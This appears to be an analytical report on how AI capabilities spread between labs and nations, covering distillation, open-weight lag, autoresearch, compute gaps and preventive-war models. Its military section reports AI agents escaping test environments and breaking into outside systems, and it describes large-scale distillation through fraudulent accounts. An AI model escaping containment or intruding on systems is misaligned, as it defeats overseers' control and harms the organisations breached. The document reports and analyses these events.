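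People who change jobs carry knowledge that never appears in a paper. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information but can't stop researchers from taking their general know-how to a new employer. It adds that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, so know-how can also move between countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Movement between American companies therefore probably spreads more know-how than movement from the United States to China.

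A developer can also copy a method after seeing only that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced most of their own research. Leaders also read the academic literature and can copy their followers, especially those that publish their models.

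That last point is an argument against the idea that a developer can catch up by copying, but it supports the possibility that a group could accelerate together. Two-way exchange raises the eigenvalue while leaving the distance between developers about the same.

### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation mostly transfers abilities from leading developers to followers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

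Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens of text, or nearly 8,000 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were equally long, the amounts would be as follows.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at MiniMax's estimated average | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 billion | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
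| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into a smaller one, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax would have had 25 times that amount and DeepSeek about a quarter of it. The token count may understate what DeepSeek gained, because a grade takes few tokens but can guide a lot of training.

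Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but its account does not include the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports that it already supported. Its claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to establish than the number of exchanges, and the account does not measure that dependence.

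The accusations have grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News, says that Anthropic now names seven laboratories and attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba's operation alone. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

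China's government rejects the charge. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry's reply to a US government advisory. The ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, several researchers replied that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

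Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far, though it calls this guess weak. At 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 points behind. If distillation is worth a threefold increase in compute, it recovers 7 of those points and leaves a gap of 8.

Epoch AI also measured an average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and closed models in the first months of 2026. The exact match is a coincidence, because three is only one reading of "several" and the tenfold difference covers all compute, including compute used for experiments and customers. The calculation still makes it plausible that distillation halves the gap to the leaders.

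Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than its teacher. R1 correctly answered 71.5 percent of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters reached 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion reached 33.8 percent. Students may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. A developer still needs its own practice environments to train a model by trial and error.

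When a follower secretly distills the leader's model, the leader gets almost nothing back. In Burtsev's terms, that raises one entry in the matrix and leaves the opposite entry near zero. The leader can still study followers' methods and parameters if they publish them, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have often done. If they keep everything private, distillation helps them catch up without making the group's loop much stronger.

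### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models indicates how long an ability takes to reach everyone with enough chips to run it. Raschka (2026) gives the latest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He compares an open-weight model with the first publicly released closed model that scored as high on a combined index.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's parameters became public on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so two good-faith estimates can differ by a month. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

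Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) give other estimates, including one based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
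| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

The general lag has stayed between 3 and 4.5 months for more than a year, but these figures probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public test questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The cybersecurity estimate also suggests that the lag in an ability governments care about can be longer than the average.

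Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it. With a similar delay, open models that trail the best public model by three months would be seven months behind the best model in existence.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Eight points in four months corresponds to 24 points a year. If the leaders now gain 29 points a year, as dprkay's reading of METR's data suggests for Anthropic, a four-month lag amounts to nearly 10 points. But followers that keep the same lag behind an accelerating leader must be accelerating too. The lag can't show whether they do this by learning from the leader or by buying more chips and doing more research of their own.

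### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small program that lets anyone with a suitable chip run an AI research agent. The agent starts with code for training a small language model. According to VentureBeat, it reads the code, makes a change, trains the model for about five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text not used in training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, undoes it if not, and then tries another. One overnight run included 126 experiments.

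Karpathy left the agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 percent. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes sped up training by 11 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an 11 percent gain is about five weeks of progress. However, nobody has shown that these changes would help a leading developer's models. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, tried the program overnight on one of the company's models.

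The agent can find things that skilled people have missed. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a session of ten and a half hours that improved the score by 2.82 percent. The agent noticed that one group of parameters lacked regularisation, a standard safeguard against fitting the training data too closely, even though skilled researchers had maintained the training code for months.

Much of the gain came from a simpler change, halving the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. A smaller batch lets the model make more adjustments in five minutes. This was the largest improvement in that session and also in *AutoScientists* (2026), where nine agents ran 75 experiments and kept seven improvements, and the batch size accounted for about half of the total gain. A change that helps because training stops after five minutes may be useless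 in a run that lasts three months. And when agents in different places keep finding the same change, their gains can't be added together.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the agents with ordinary search software that has no language model. Each method had 24 hours to lower its score, an error measure that started at about 0.991.

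| Method | Final error |
|---|---|
| Agent using the open-weight model Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Best conventional search method | 0.9768 |
| Conventional search combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The conventional method did as well as one of the best models then available. Language models had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials, while search software used no knowledge of how training works. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The comparison used early 2026 models to tune a network of about 50 million parameters, so it is weak evidence of what current agents could do with a harder research problem.

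The comparison between the two agents is more useful for outsiders. The agent using a free, downloadable model achieved about two-thirds of the Claude agent's improvement. Ferreira and colleagues ran each method only three times and the results varied a lot, so the fraction is rough. But a university group without access to a leading company's model could evidently have made much of the same progress.

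### Is secrecy closing the channels?

Some people think leading companies now keep so much to themselves that improvements no longer spread as they once did. Anthropic removed parts of METR's assessment because they might help other developers. Competitors also can't distill a model that is kept for internal use, because they can't query it. Of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

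*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives a reason this would matter. Anyone who can see the best current solution can make small improvements to it, while someone who can't has to surpass it with a larger leap, which is harder and rarer. Secrecy would therefore hurt the kind of incremental work that made up most of the autoresearch results. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that followers' progress could slow substantially if leaders keep their advances private, though followers would still catch up eventually as long as some progress remained shared.

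What a developer learns from customers' sessions is especially easy to keep private, because those sessions never appear in a paper or in a released model's code. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could come to dominate one area of capability, potentially by training directly on users' feedback. A follower can copy the resulting behaviour through distillation, but has to repeat this as the model changes.

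There is also good evidence that the channels remain open. If secrecy had closed them by 2026, the general lag should have grown a great deal, and it hasn't. Companies have to sell access to their models to pay for compute, and any customer could distill those models. Anthropic has taken countermeasures against distillation, but one competitor redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The researchers who expected more secrecy also mentioned leaks and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

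The work of Mertens and colleagues suggests that secrets weren't the main source of a lead. They found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They also found large private advantages, with one major developer using compute about 60 times as efficiently as typical small developers, but this mattered mostly for small models. The data end in March 2025, before AI did much of the leading companies' research, so private methods may have become more valuable since.

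Secrecy has probably reduced the flow of published methods from the leaders, while distillation and followers' own research have made up for much of the loss. That would keep the lag steady, but the group's loop could still weaken. If a leader and a follower each return 0.6 to themselves, and the follower gains 0.8 from the leader while the leader gains 0.2 from the follower, the eigenvalue is 1. If the leader's secrecy cuts the follower's gain to 0.2, the eigenvalue falls to 0.8, even though the leader still learns as much as before from what the follower publishes.

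However, the leader may use its unreleased model to speed up its own research and raise its own return above 0.6. This happens in Burtsev's closed laboratories, where the leader's own return is 1.00 and its rivals learn little from it. If the leading companies withhold their models for longer, the most important measurements will be of single companies, such as METR's of Anthropic, and outsiders will need those companies' permission to make them.

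## Judging who gains power and how fast

A leading developer that keeps its best model for its own research may extend its lead, but how far depends on whether and when its rivals speed up too. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader, both progress at the same pace, and AI then doubles the leader's pace. The follower might double its pace on the same day, because both companies bought the same new coding tool. It might do so three months later, when its own models reach the capability that sped up the leader, or it might not speed up at all.

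| When the follower's pace doubles | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Three months later | 6 | 3 months |
| Never (gap after one year) | 15 | 7.5 months |

In the middle case, the follower is still three months behind by the calendar, but the leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time. In the last case, the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress in a year and the follower makes 12, so the gap grows from three months' worth of progress to 15.

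Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models as in the right-hand column. That lag has been steady, but the gap could still be growing, as in the middle row. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The gap stays wider only while the faster pace lasts. If the leader falls back to its old pace, the follower continues at double speed for another three months and cuts the gap from six months to three. But if the pace doubles every year, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the original rate, then 12, then 24 in successive years. A small lead would therefore be far more valuable under a self-sustaining acceleration than under a temporary speed-up.

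### Whether use favours the leader

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicts that being ahead will be a bigger advantage once models learn from their work. The best model would attract the most users and the hardest tasks, and would learn the most from them. Customers would also find it harder to switch. Today Patel can start a program with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but replacing a model that had learned an organisation's work would be like replacing an employee with months of experience.

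In December 2025, Patel was more doubtful. People had expected the leader to gain a lasting advantage from chat users and from machine-written training data, but competition between the largest developers had become fiercer. Patel suspected that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering kept cancelling out any lead. He also expected continual learning to arrive in an early, partial form that rivals would soon copy.

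That record is good evidence that rivals can copy methods, but weaker evidence about the advantage gained from experience, because models have so far learned little from most of their users. If error falls as experience to the power of −0.3, as assumed earlier, a developer with three times its rival's experience would make 28 percent fewer errors. The advantage would stay at 28 percent unless the leader's share of use kept growing. If customers switched to the leader until it had ten times its rival's experience, it would make half as many errors as the rival.

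Switching costs could slow that movement, since they also discourage customers who have already trained a follower's model from leaving it. They would favour whichever developer was ahead when continual learning arrived, and make it harder for a better model to displace that developer later.

### Which countries each loop favours

A state's position depends on whether the resources a feedback loop requires are inside its borders. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson et al., Forethought, 2025) analyzes this for the software, chip technology and chip production loops.

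If software improvements alone are enough to drive an intelligence explosion, power goes to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of these owners are American, so the United States is the most likely place for such an explosion, and a large one could concentrate power in a single country or even a single company. If progress also needs better chips, the United States would depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have large parts of the semiconductor industry. If progress needs many more factories, mines and power stations, China and the Gulf states become much more important because they can expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues add that authoritarian governments might generally have an advantage over democracies in that case.

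Power can be spread across more countries and still be shared unequally. A country that controls one irreplaceable step in making chips has more power than one that mines a common metal, because only the first could hold up everyone else.

Who gains power also depends on how far software improves before the slower loops matter. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and hardware gradually becomes the main source of progress. China would then have years to use its industrial strength. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months and produces technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. The country that led in software might then begin the industrial stage so far ahead that its rival's existing factories gave it little advantage.

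China's strength in physical industry is reflected in its AI companies. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms and Found China's*, describes a study by the research organisation RAND. It found that American AI developers work more on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while Chinese ones work more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. Developers of general-purpose models make up only about a fifth of the AI firms in each country. These counts support Forethought's view that China would gain more from the industrial route than from the software one, though they don't measure how good the firms' robots are.

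### The gap in compute between the United States and China

The software route depends on chips that already exist, and the United States has far more of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly seven to one and estimates that American laboratories are six to nine months ahead.

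The gap in chip production is even wider. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, which is 43 to 111 times as many. These comparisons leave out other Chinese chipmakers, and companies outside the United States buy some of the American chips. But if China had to rely on Huawei for new chips, its share of the world's compute would probably shrink.

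Satellite images give an independent check on a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that this site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

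Electricity is China's main advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China is building power supplies rapidly, which could help it narrow the AI gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. This ratio of about 2.3 to one is much smaller than the gap in compute, partly because many data centres don't run AI.

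More electricity can't fully make up for a shortage of good chips. Epoch AI projects that the power for Horinger's computers will roughly double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, but that its computing capacity will rise only 74 percent. China's advantage in electricity would become much more valuable if the country could buy or make better chips, or if a lack of electricity stopped American companies from installing theirs.

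National totals also don't show how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why five times the compute might give the United States a lead of only three to six months. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China has 15 percent and puts two-thirds of it into one national effort, which gives that effort 10 percent, the top of OpenAI's range. If China instead has a ninth as much compute as the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's total, China's share is about 8 percent, and two-thirds of that is near the bottom of OpenAI's range. China could therefore have one project as large as some American ones while having far less compute overall.

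### What more compute buys

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because experiments and AI researchers can't all work usefully in parallel. It is roughly the square root of the compute advantage, so if each country combined all its chips in one project, the United States would have nine times the compute and do research about three times as fast.

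Even the 1.9-fold advantage would add almost 11 months to the lead every year, measured at the follower's pace. The gap between the models hasn't grown that quickly, so something must have offset much of the advantage. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that Chinese developers have been narrowing the gap by being more efficient. American agencies accuse six of them of training on American models, but analysts say this isn't the only explanation.

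Copying a model doesn't supply the chips to run it, so Parrack thinks America's real advantage is in compute. In Parrack's view, China could erase a model lead of a few months overnight through theft or distillation, but would need years to match America's compute. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, which amounts to nine units of compute to China's one. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If three American laboratories each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15 to one.

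These calculations treat every chip as equally available to the state, but American companies own most of the chips, and their customers already use many of them. A government would need contracts or legal powers to redirect that compute, and the economy would lose the work the chips had been doing.

### Ding's theory of technology and national power

A country that can run nine times as many AI workers gains nothing from the extra ones until somebody finds work for them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed a theory of national power around this problem in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, which improve work in many industries, matter more to a country's rise than dominating the newest industries and keeping most of the profits, which a common view holds to be decisive. The country that gains most is the one that spreads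 such a technology most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. This takes many competent engineers, and schools and companies that teach practical skills, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had more people who could build and maintain machinery than its rivals did, so mechanisation spread through many trades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power as its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the late twentieth century Japan excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to America's wider use of computers and larger supply of software engineers.

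With only three cases, we can't separate the effect of adoption from other differences between these countries. For example, the United States had far more land and people than Britain, and Japan had a financial crash in the early 1990s. The cases are good evidence that leading in an invention doesn't guarantee power, but because they took place over decades, they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a technology spread in a few years.

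A lead in models matters less when adoption is slow, because a country that adopts faster has time to catch up. Suppose country A's models are six months ahead of country B's, but organisations in A take five years to bring a new ability into general use and those in B take three. B has the ability in general use after three and a half years, a year and a half before A. If capable agents make adoption five times as fast in both countries, A needs one year and B needs just over 13 months, including its six-month delay, so A finishes first.

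### The case that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of social transformation more than AI capability will. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster but clinical trials take years, and ask whether simulation or better regulation could shorten that delay. A country that reformed its institutions could therefore gain more from the same models than one that didn't.

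Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. Electricity is the standard historical example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about forty years to get the main productivity gains from it. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

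AI might find ways around such obstacles, but technologik points out that this takes time too. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies got around the constraints on Western companies by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. They still needed years of trials, regulatory work and changes to their organisations before they transformed the industry.

### The reply that capable agents would spread quickly

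Patel thinks slow diffusion has become an excuse for models that can't yet do most jobs. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and that an AI with human-level abilities could do the same. It could read instructions, ask questions and learn how a company worked, so the company wouldn't need to redesign its factory.

Patel adds that such an AI would be easier to hire than a person, partly because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers often can't tell which applicants are good, and a bad hire is expensive, but a company that was happy with one copy of a model could start another. On this view, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast companies will adopt AI, because electric motors, unlike AI, couldn't help managers reorganise the factory.

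The comparison with immigrants also shows where the reply is weakest. A skilled foreign surgeon may need years of exams and supervised work before a hospital in a new country lets them operate. Unlike an AI, an immigrant can sign contracts and answer for their mistakes in court. An AI would face similar or greater barriers in medicine, law and aviation, but much lower ones in programming or market research, where a customer can check the work and bears most of the risk.

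Spending on AI partly supports Patel and Byrnes. The rapid growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue shows that organisations can adopt AI quickly when it does something they want. But Patel puts the yearly wages of knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars. If the true figure is $30 trillion, the two companies' combined revenue of $105 billion a year is about a third of one percent of that. Revenue could still be this small either because the models lack abilities or because customers are slow to use the ones they have.

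AI companies might get around slow customers by trading mainly with one another. Technologik describes a scenario in which an AI laboratory orders a data centre from a second automated business, which buys metal from a third, with hardly any people involved. Such an economy could grow quickly without waiting for consumers to change their habits. It would still need land, grid connections and legal permission, so a government could hinder or help it.

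### Adoption by country

The widest international comparison is Microsoft's estimate of how many people of working age use generative AI. It covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The fullest account of the second-quarter 2026 results is IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Place | Share of working-age people using generative AI |
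|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| Richer countries ("Global North") | 28.8% |
| Poorer countries ("Global South") | 16.2% |
| World | 18.8% |

The United States leads in models and chips but ranks only 21st in adoption, which fits Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it. The ranking is a weak measure of power by itself because it doesn't account for population size. A third of America's working-age population is about 70 million people, several times the entire population of the United Arab Emirates.

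World adoption of AI rose by about one percentage point in the quarter. At that rate, it would take almost eight years to reach half of the working-age population. That would be faster than the spread of electricity, but much longer than a lead of several months in models. Some countries can move much faster than the average, as South Korea did when it gained 3.5 points in the same quarter. The adoption gap between richer and poorer countries is still growing.

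In Microsoft's measure, someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. Ding's theory is about productive use throughout industry. The share of firms that have changed how they work, or the hours of work that AI does in each sector, would measure that better. A survey of users could also miss a highly automated factory with few employees.

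Everlyn and colleagues report that the chatbot Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, equal to about a quarter of China's population. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers emphasise adoption, efficiency and physical uses of AI, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. If Ding is right and adoption stays slow, this policy could serve China better than trying to match the best American model. But if AI research soon accelerates sharply, it could leave China with too little compute for the part of the contest that matters most.

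### Military power that needs little adoption

Armed forces are large organisations too, so much of the argument about slow adoption applies to them. An army can't use AI well in logistics or planning until it has changed its procedures, retrained officers and connected old equipment. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity changed warfare broadly but slowly, and that AI may do the same.

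Some military technologies can give a state power before they spread widely. The United States built and used atomic bombs within a few years through one secret project, without changing how most of its factories or soldiers worked. A state with a similarly concentrated AI capability could gain power long before AI had any visible effect on its economy.

Breaking into computers may be the closest current example. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and got into government systems in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. None of this required an army or ministry to adopt anything. A government could direct similarly capable agents at a rival's networks as soon as it had the model and enough chips.

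Defence depends much more on adoption than attack does. Parrack argues that nine times the compute would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. But those defenders can protect a hospital or a power company only if its managers give them access to its systems and install the fixes they recommend. A country with the best models and slow institutions could therefore become very good at attacking others while its own systems stayed exposed.

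## Judging whether a fast shift in power leads to conflict

A state that expects to lose power to a rival can accept a weaker position later or go to war while it is still strong. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. Anyone who argues that AI will lead to war has to explain why the two sides would fail to reach that settlement.

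### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist James Fearon gave two main explanations for why states go to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets about its strength and reasons to mislead the other. Or they may agree about everything but still be unable to rely on a deal, because nobody can force a state to keep its promises once it has become stronger. Political scientists call this second difficulty a commitment problem.

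In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state A and a declining state B divide benefits, such as territory or influence, worth a total of 1 each year. A demands a share, and B accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year onwards. The discount factor, δ (delta), is how much next year's benefits count relative to this year's, so at δ = 0.9 they count for 90 percent as much. War's one-time cost to B, spread over all later years, is c a year.

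If B fights now, its average yearly benefit is:

1 − p₁ − c

If B accepts, the most A can offer is everything this year. From next year, A will demand so much that B is only just willing to agree, which leaves B with what a war would give it then. The average is:

(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × (1 − p₂ − c)

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)c

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.1, and A's chance of winning jumps from 0.40 to 0.60. B gets an average of 0.50 a year if it fights and at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37 if it accepts, so it attacks. The condition is met because 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.14, which is far above 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

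Both states lose by fighting. If A loses as much from war as B does, A gets only 0.30 a year from fighting, and a permanent deal that gave B 0.55 and A 0.45 would be better for both. But A could demand 0.70 next year, and B would have no better choice than to agree. Fearon points out that B fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, and that it can have this reason to fight even if it doesn't expect an attack or think that A is greedy.

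If A's chance rises by only 0.02 a year, 0.9 × 0.42 − 0.40 is below zero, so B doesn't attack. A can keep the peace by demanding 32 percent of the benefits this year, instead of the 50 percent it could demand if its power weren't growing. The same test applies to each step of a longer rise, so whether B attacks depends more on how fast A's power grows than on how much it grows in total.

| Time A's chance takes to rise from 0.40 to 0.60 | Rise per year | δp₂ − p₁ in the first year (B attacks above 0.01) | Does B attack? |
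|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.067 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 4 years | 0.05 | 0.005 | No |
| 10 years | 0.02 | −0.022 | No |

With these values, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 5.6 percentage points in a year. Negotiating more often hardly changes this limit, which is still a little over 5 points a year if the two sides bargain every month.

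Under the more general condition in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining breaks down when the shift in power during one period exceeds what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, the declining state makes the offers, which matters a great deal. If B makes them in the example, A will accept 0.50 per year after the jump, since that is all it would get from a war. B then averages 0.55 from peace and 0.50 from fighting, so it doesn't attack. Starting a war would take a jump of about 26 points, compared with 6 when A makes the demands. Real negotiations probably fall between these two cases.

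The harm war would do to B matters too, but only when it is large. If that harm were 0.5 a year instead of 0.1, B would do just as well by accepting as by fighting, even if A took everything from next year on. Nuclear war would easily do B that much harm, but a cyberattack might do very little. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about attacks that would do B little harm at first but could escalate than about a deliberate decision to start a major war.

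### From AI progress to military power

The condition requires a change in the chance of winning a war, and nobody knows how to calculate that change from a measure of AI progress. Anthropic's doubled pace of improvement could raise the American chance of victory by several percentage points a year, or it could have no effect.

The link may also be uneven. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. Any of these would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Years of steady progress might then barely change the balance of power until one system worked and shifted it suddenly. Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could defeat such systems, and that even a superintelligence, an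 AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

The most extreme view is that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of this above 50% if only one country builds it. In that case p₂ is close to 1, and no treaty signed beforehand would bind the winner.

States would also have to agree about what was happening, since in the model both know exactly how power will shift. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to show what can go wrong when they disagree. Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Their estimated chances of winning added up to more than 1, and Russia refused to compromise. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to fight.

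A government with a powerful unreleased model would have the same difficulty. Satellite images can show a rival how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms run there. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that the uncertainty will grow as developers keep their best models internal for longer. Greater openness might reduce it, though a government that learned how far behind it was could become more willing to attack.

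The historical record supports a modest version of the theory, in which fear of decline probably makes other causes of war more dangerous more often than it causes a war by itself. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, which made them more willing to risk a war, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

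Conflict could also occur without a direct war between the main rivals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares an AI race with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but made wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. Fearon's model has only two states and one kind of war, so it can't estimate this risk.

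### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that governments deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it would have little reason to try.

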